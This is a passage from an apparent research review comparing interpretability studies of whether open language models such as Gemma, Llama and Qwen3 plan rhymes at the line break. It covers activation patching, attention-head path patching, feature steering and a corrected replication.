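If Gemma 3 27B moves rhyme information from the cue word to the line break, it must do so through attention. Replacing the output of any single attention head at the line break had no measurable effect. Ma and Rui therefore ranked heads by how strongly they attended from the line break to the cue word, and replaced several at once. Replacing two or three heads had almost no effect, but replacing five produced the new rhyme in 46% of lines.

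These five heads are in layers 28 and 30, and three of them give at least 95% of their attention to the cue word. To isolate their role, Ma and Rui used path patching, which has two steps:

1. Run the "fright" prompt with only the cue word's activation replaced by the one for "fear", and save what each of the five heads then writes at the line break.
2. Run the original "fright" prompt again and insert only those saved outputs.

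The second run produced the new rhyme in 57% of lines, about 90% of the 63% achieved by replacing the entire activation at the best layer. Equally large sets of random heads, or of heads that attend to the comma, had no effect, and replacing MLP outputs at the line break had none either. The 90% is uncertain because there were so few prompt pairs, and Ma and Rui note that its confidence interval extends past 100%.

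The experiment explains how rhyme information reaches the line break, but that information comes from a word the model has already read. If the heads copy the sound of "fear", the line break contains a constraint on the ending rather than a chosen ending. The patched lines fit this. For example, with "joy" as the source, one line about laughing children continued "until they all became a toy", which rhymes but makes little sense.

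The prompts in each pair also shared the opening words of the second line, such as "and hoped that", and Ma and Rui scored only the rhyme. Their result is therefore about forward planning and can't show whether the upcoming rhyme influenced the words before it.

### Gemma 2 2B on a couplet and on code

Nainani and colleagues started from SAE features in Gemma 2 2B and gave each one a label. They used two criteria for planning:

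- **Future-token encoding:** a later word is among the tokens that the feature's decoder direction promotes most.
- **Precursor influence:** subtracting this direction changes the next token and at least one more token before the later word, and the later word disappears from the output.

A feature that meets both criteria counts as planning. If it promotes the later word but has an effect only immediately before that word, it counts as improvisation. A case counts as undecided if the word was already in the prompt or if steering produced nonsense.

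Given the carrot couplet from the Haiku study, the instruction-trained model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No feature met both criteria. Features that promote "habit" mattered only at the final step. One group of features behind that step responded to sounds such as "et", and another responded to compulsion, as in "had to grab". Lindsey and colleagues had expected Haiku to improvise in this way.

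The same model seemed to plan in some programming tasks. Of 60 tasks it solved correctly, the researchers labelled 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, and gave the other 36 neither label. In one task, the model had to sort pairs by their second element, which has index 1 in Python. A feature that promotes "1" was active before the model wrote the comma that introduces the sorting rule. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program no longer sorted by the second element.

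Another example is less convincing. The task was to compute the nth tetrahedral number, whose formula contains $n+2$. The earliest feature for this "2" was at the model's first layer, on the word "find" in the task description. In the usual wording of such tasks, "find" comes before the name of the number, so the feature couldn't depend on which formula was needed. Suppressing it made the model try a recursive solution without a "2". But anything that changes the approach will also change the tokens in between and may remove the later token, so an intervention can satisfy the second criterion without removing a plan.

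Nainani and colleagues also ran the base version of the model on the 24 labelled tasks. It solved all 11 that the instruction-trained model had improvised but only 7 of the 13 that it had planned. In the tetrahedral task, the base model had features for the correct "2" and for a minus sign that led to a wrong formula. Suppressing the minus-sign feature corrected the answer. Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction training refines planning rather than creating it. That is plausible, but the base model may have failed more of the planned tasks because they were harder.

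### Steering the line break in small models

In September 2026, Jacopin tried to reproduce the Haiku position sweep, in which steering affected the last word only at the line break. Jacopin used Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen3 0.6B and Qwen3 1.7B. The main test covered seven combinations of model, public transcoder and rhyme family.

When prompts stopped just before the last word of a four-line poem, steering worked at only one position in each of the seven combinations. That position was the final token of the prompt in six combinations and the token before it in the seventh. Steering at the line breaks had no effect, which is consistent with improvisation.

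Jacopin then stopped the prompt at the line break after the third line, so the model had to write the whole fourth line. In Gemma 2 2B, the intervention suppressed features for the existing "-out" rhyme and injected one for "around". The new line opened with "around" in 703 of 720 samples, and in none without steering. A typical line was "Around the town, she went about", which still rhymes with "about" in the third line. The feature had made the model write "around" immediately rather than plan to end the line with it.

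Excluding lines that just repeated "around" at the end, 23 of the 720 steered lines ended in the "-ound" family, compared with 17 unsteered ones, which is no clear difference. With those lines included, the counts were 38 and 21. Under stricter criteria, the steered count fell below the unsteered one, and Jacopin takes this to mean that steering removed new rhymes the model would have produced by itself. That interpretation is too strong, because the strictest criterion excludes every line that contains "around", which leaves at most 17 steered lines to count.

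Steering at the line break never clearly redirected the rhyme in 8,640 lines across four combinations of model and transcoder. The test could have detected success rates as low as about 1–6%, depending on the combination, far below Haiku's 70%.

### Random features and different transcoders

Almost any feature that promotes a word will make that word more likely when injected at the final token of a prompt. To measure this, Jacopin injected random features in three of the combinations. Most random features, like the chosen ones, made their own word more likely only at the final token, but the chosen features had larger effects. No random feature raised its own word's probability above 0.003, while the chosen features raised theirs to 0.48 in Gemma and 0.85 in Llama. In the Qwen3 combination, the chosen feature reached only 0.009, about four times the best random one.

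The other four combinations, all with Qwen3, never raised the injected word's probability above five in a million. Jacopin attributes the differences to the transcoders rather than the models. But one developer made all the Gemma and Llama transcoders and another made all the Qwen3 ones, so the two explanations are hard to separate. The comparison within Qwen3 0.6B is more informative. For the same rhyme family, the best probability was 0.009 with one transcoder and under two in a million with another. Even this gap may come mostly from which feature Jacopin injected.

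Jacopin also counted how many active features promoted the coming rhyme. In Gemma, none of the features active at line breaks did, compared with 0.28% of those active at mid-line tokens. The other combinations showed no meaningful excess at the line break either. This search could miss a plan whose features don't directly promote a rhyming word.

### Replacing everything at the line break

Patching doesn't require choosing features, because it transfers the model's whole state at a token. Jacopin did this in Gemma 2 2B with pairs of poems whose first three lines differed only in the last word of the third. With the activation at the line break replaced in every layer, the fourth line used the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 samples, compared with 4 without patching. The difference could easily be due to chance, and the test could have detected a rate of 1.4%.

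The model rhymed with the third line in 357 of the 1,260 unpatched samples, so at most about 28% of the lines had a rhyme that patching could redirect. Patching didn't reduce the number of rhymes, which was 384 with the patch. The activations at the line break differed between the two poems, with a cosine similarity as low as 0.925. As in most of Ma and Rui's models, the information was present at the line break, but the model didn't use it for the rhyme.

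The experiment left the cue word unpatched, so the model could still attend to it. The result rules out a plan that depends on the line break alone, but it can't show whether Gemma 2 2B attends to the cue word or uses some other route. Patching the cue word in the same poems, as Ma and Rui did in other models, would help answer this.

### A corrected replication

*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) had earlier reported replicating the Haiku result in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, describing a "planning site" where steering sharply changed the rhyme. "Prolepsis" is Jacopin's term for an early commitment that no later layer corrects. In July 2026, a revised version acknowledged that this site was the final token of the prompt, not the line break, so the paper had replicated only the shape of the Haiku result.

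The revision also corrected a measurement error. The code had fed the transcoder activations from after the MLP, but the transcoder was trained on activations from before it. As a result, three rhyme features had seemed active at the final token, with values of 0.98, 0.25 and 0.36. With the correct input, all three were exactly zero. The steering results didn't depend on these values, because injecting a feature uses only its decoder direction. But the "suppressed" features were already off at the position where steering worked, so suppressing them only added another perturbation to the model.

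The first version had also concluded that only transcoder features could reveal planning, because six other methods had failed in Gemma 2 2B. One of them used differences between average activations, as *What's the plan?* by Maar and colleagues did for steering. The revision limits the claim to the methods Jacopin tested. Those tests checked whether a change at the final token made one particular word the model's top prediction. Maar and colleagues had an easier target, because they accepted any word in a rhyme family, and they usually steered at the cue word, which is a better place to intervene.

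### Steering strength and missed features

The results agree much better once the cue word and the line break have separate columns.

| Study | Models | Method | Effect at the cue word | Effect at the line break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maar and colleagues | 23, from 1B to 32B | steering with average differences | new rhyme in every model | pronounced only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B |
| Ma and Rui | 14, from 0.6B to 70B | patching | new rhyme in all but the smallest Qwen3 models | only in Gemma 3 27B |
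| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | suppressing SAE features | no planning feature found | no planning feature found |
| Jacopin | 4, from 0.6B to 2.6B | injecting transcoder features; patching in Gemma 2 2B | none from injection; not patched | next word changed, rhyme did not |

Unequal steering strengths can't explain this pattern. Ma and Rui tested the largest model in each family with both steering and patching, which has no strength setting. When they steered at the line break in layers 30 to 40, Gemma 3 27B took the new rhyme in 85–95% of lines, but Qwen3 32B and Llama 3 70B still showed no effect there.

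Differences in steering strength make it risky to compare success rates between models. When Jacopin applied the average-difference method to three small models, the vector's length ranged from 4.0 in Llama 3.2 1B to 116.1 in Gemma 2 2B. Multiplying both vectors by 1.5 produces changes of very different sizes, although a long vector may be a relatively small change in a model whose own activations are long. Jacopin also fixed the layer in advance, whereas Maar and colleagues searched for the best one, so Jacopin's test was harder than the original.

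Missed features are a more serious problem for Nainani and colleagues. Their SAEs covered only MLP outputs, but in Gemma 3 27B, attention heads move the rhyme information to the line break and the MLPs there have no measurable role. If Gemma 2 2B worked the same way, these SAEs could miss the transfer. Their first criterion also requires a feature to promote the exact later word, so a feature for a rhyme sound might fail because it promotes other words with that sound. Jacopin's patching experiment addresses both limitations at the line break, at least in the base version of Gemma 2 2B, because patching would have transferred the rhyme information whatever its form.

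The type of feature may also explain why Jacopin's injections at the cue word failed while steering with average differences worked. A feature for writing a word is a poor substitute for one that represents the sound at the end of a line. Jacopin injected a feature that makes the model write "around", from layer 22 of 26 onwards. Maar and colleagues changed the model's representation of the cue word's sound in early layers, before later tokens had attended to it.

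### Model size and reading back

Gemma 2 9B uses the line break, but Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3 70B don't, so size alone doesn't determine whether a model uses it. Size may still matter within a family, since the 27-billion-parameter model is the only Gemma 3 model that uses the line break. Tokenisation isn't a sufficient explanation either. Gemma models keep the comma and the line break as separate tokens, while Qwen3 and Llama 3 merge them, but the smaller Gemma 3 models still don't use the line break. It is not known what Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B have in common that would explain why they do.

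The best explanation for most open models is that they go back to the cue word when they need it. This fits the strong effect of patching the cue word, the weak effect of patching the line break, and the Qwen3 features that direct attention back to the first line when the second is nearly over. It also fits the two heads in Gemma 2 9B, which have access to the rhyme throughout the line but mostly affect the output near the end of the line.

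Reading back differs from strict improvisation, where the rhyme affects only the last word. A model that looks up the sound three words early can write "sun and" before "rain" and score well on regeneration. It has then prepared for a rhyme without choosing one before the line began. Maar and colleagues count this as planning, but Jacopin's test would not detect it, so both can be right about the same model.

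Even the two Gemma models may not plan the way Haiku seemed to, because the evidence from them is mostly about a rhyme sound copied from the first line, not a word still to come. Maar and colleagues did try to steer towards a particular word, either "night" or "light", after a line ending in "tight". Steering at the line break changed the target word's probability by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B, so the larger model may represent individual candidate words to some extent. But the researchers tested only one prompt and measured only the last word, not whether the rest of the line changed to suit it.
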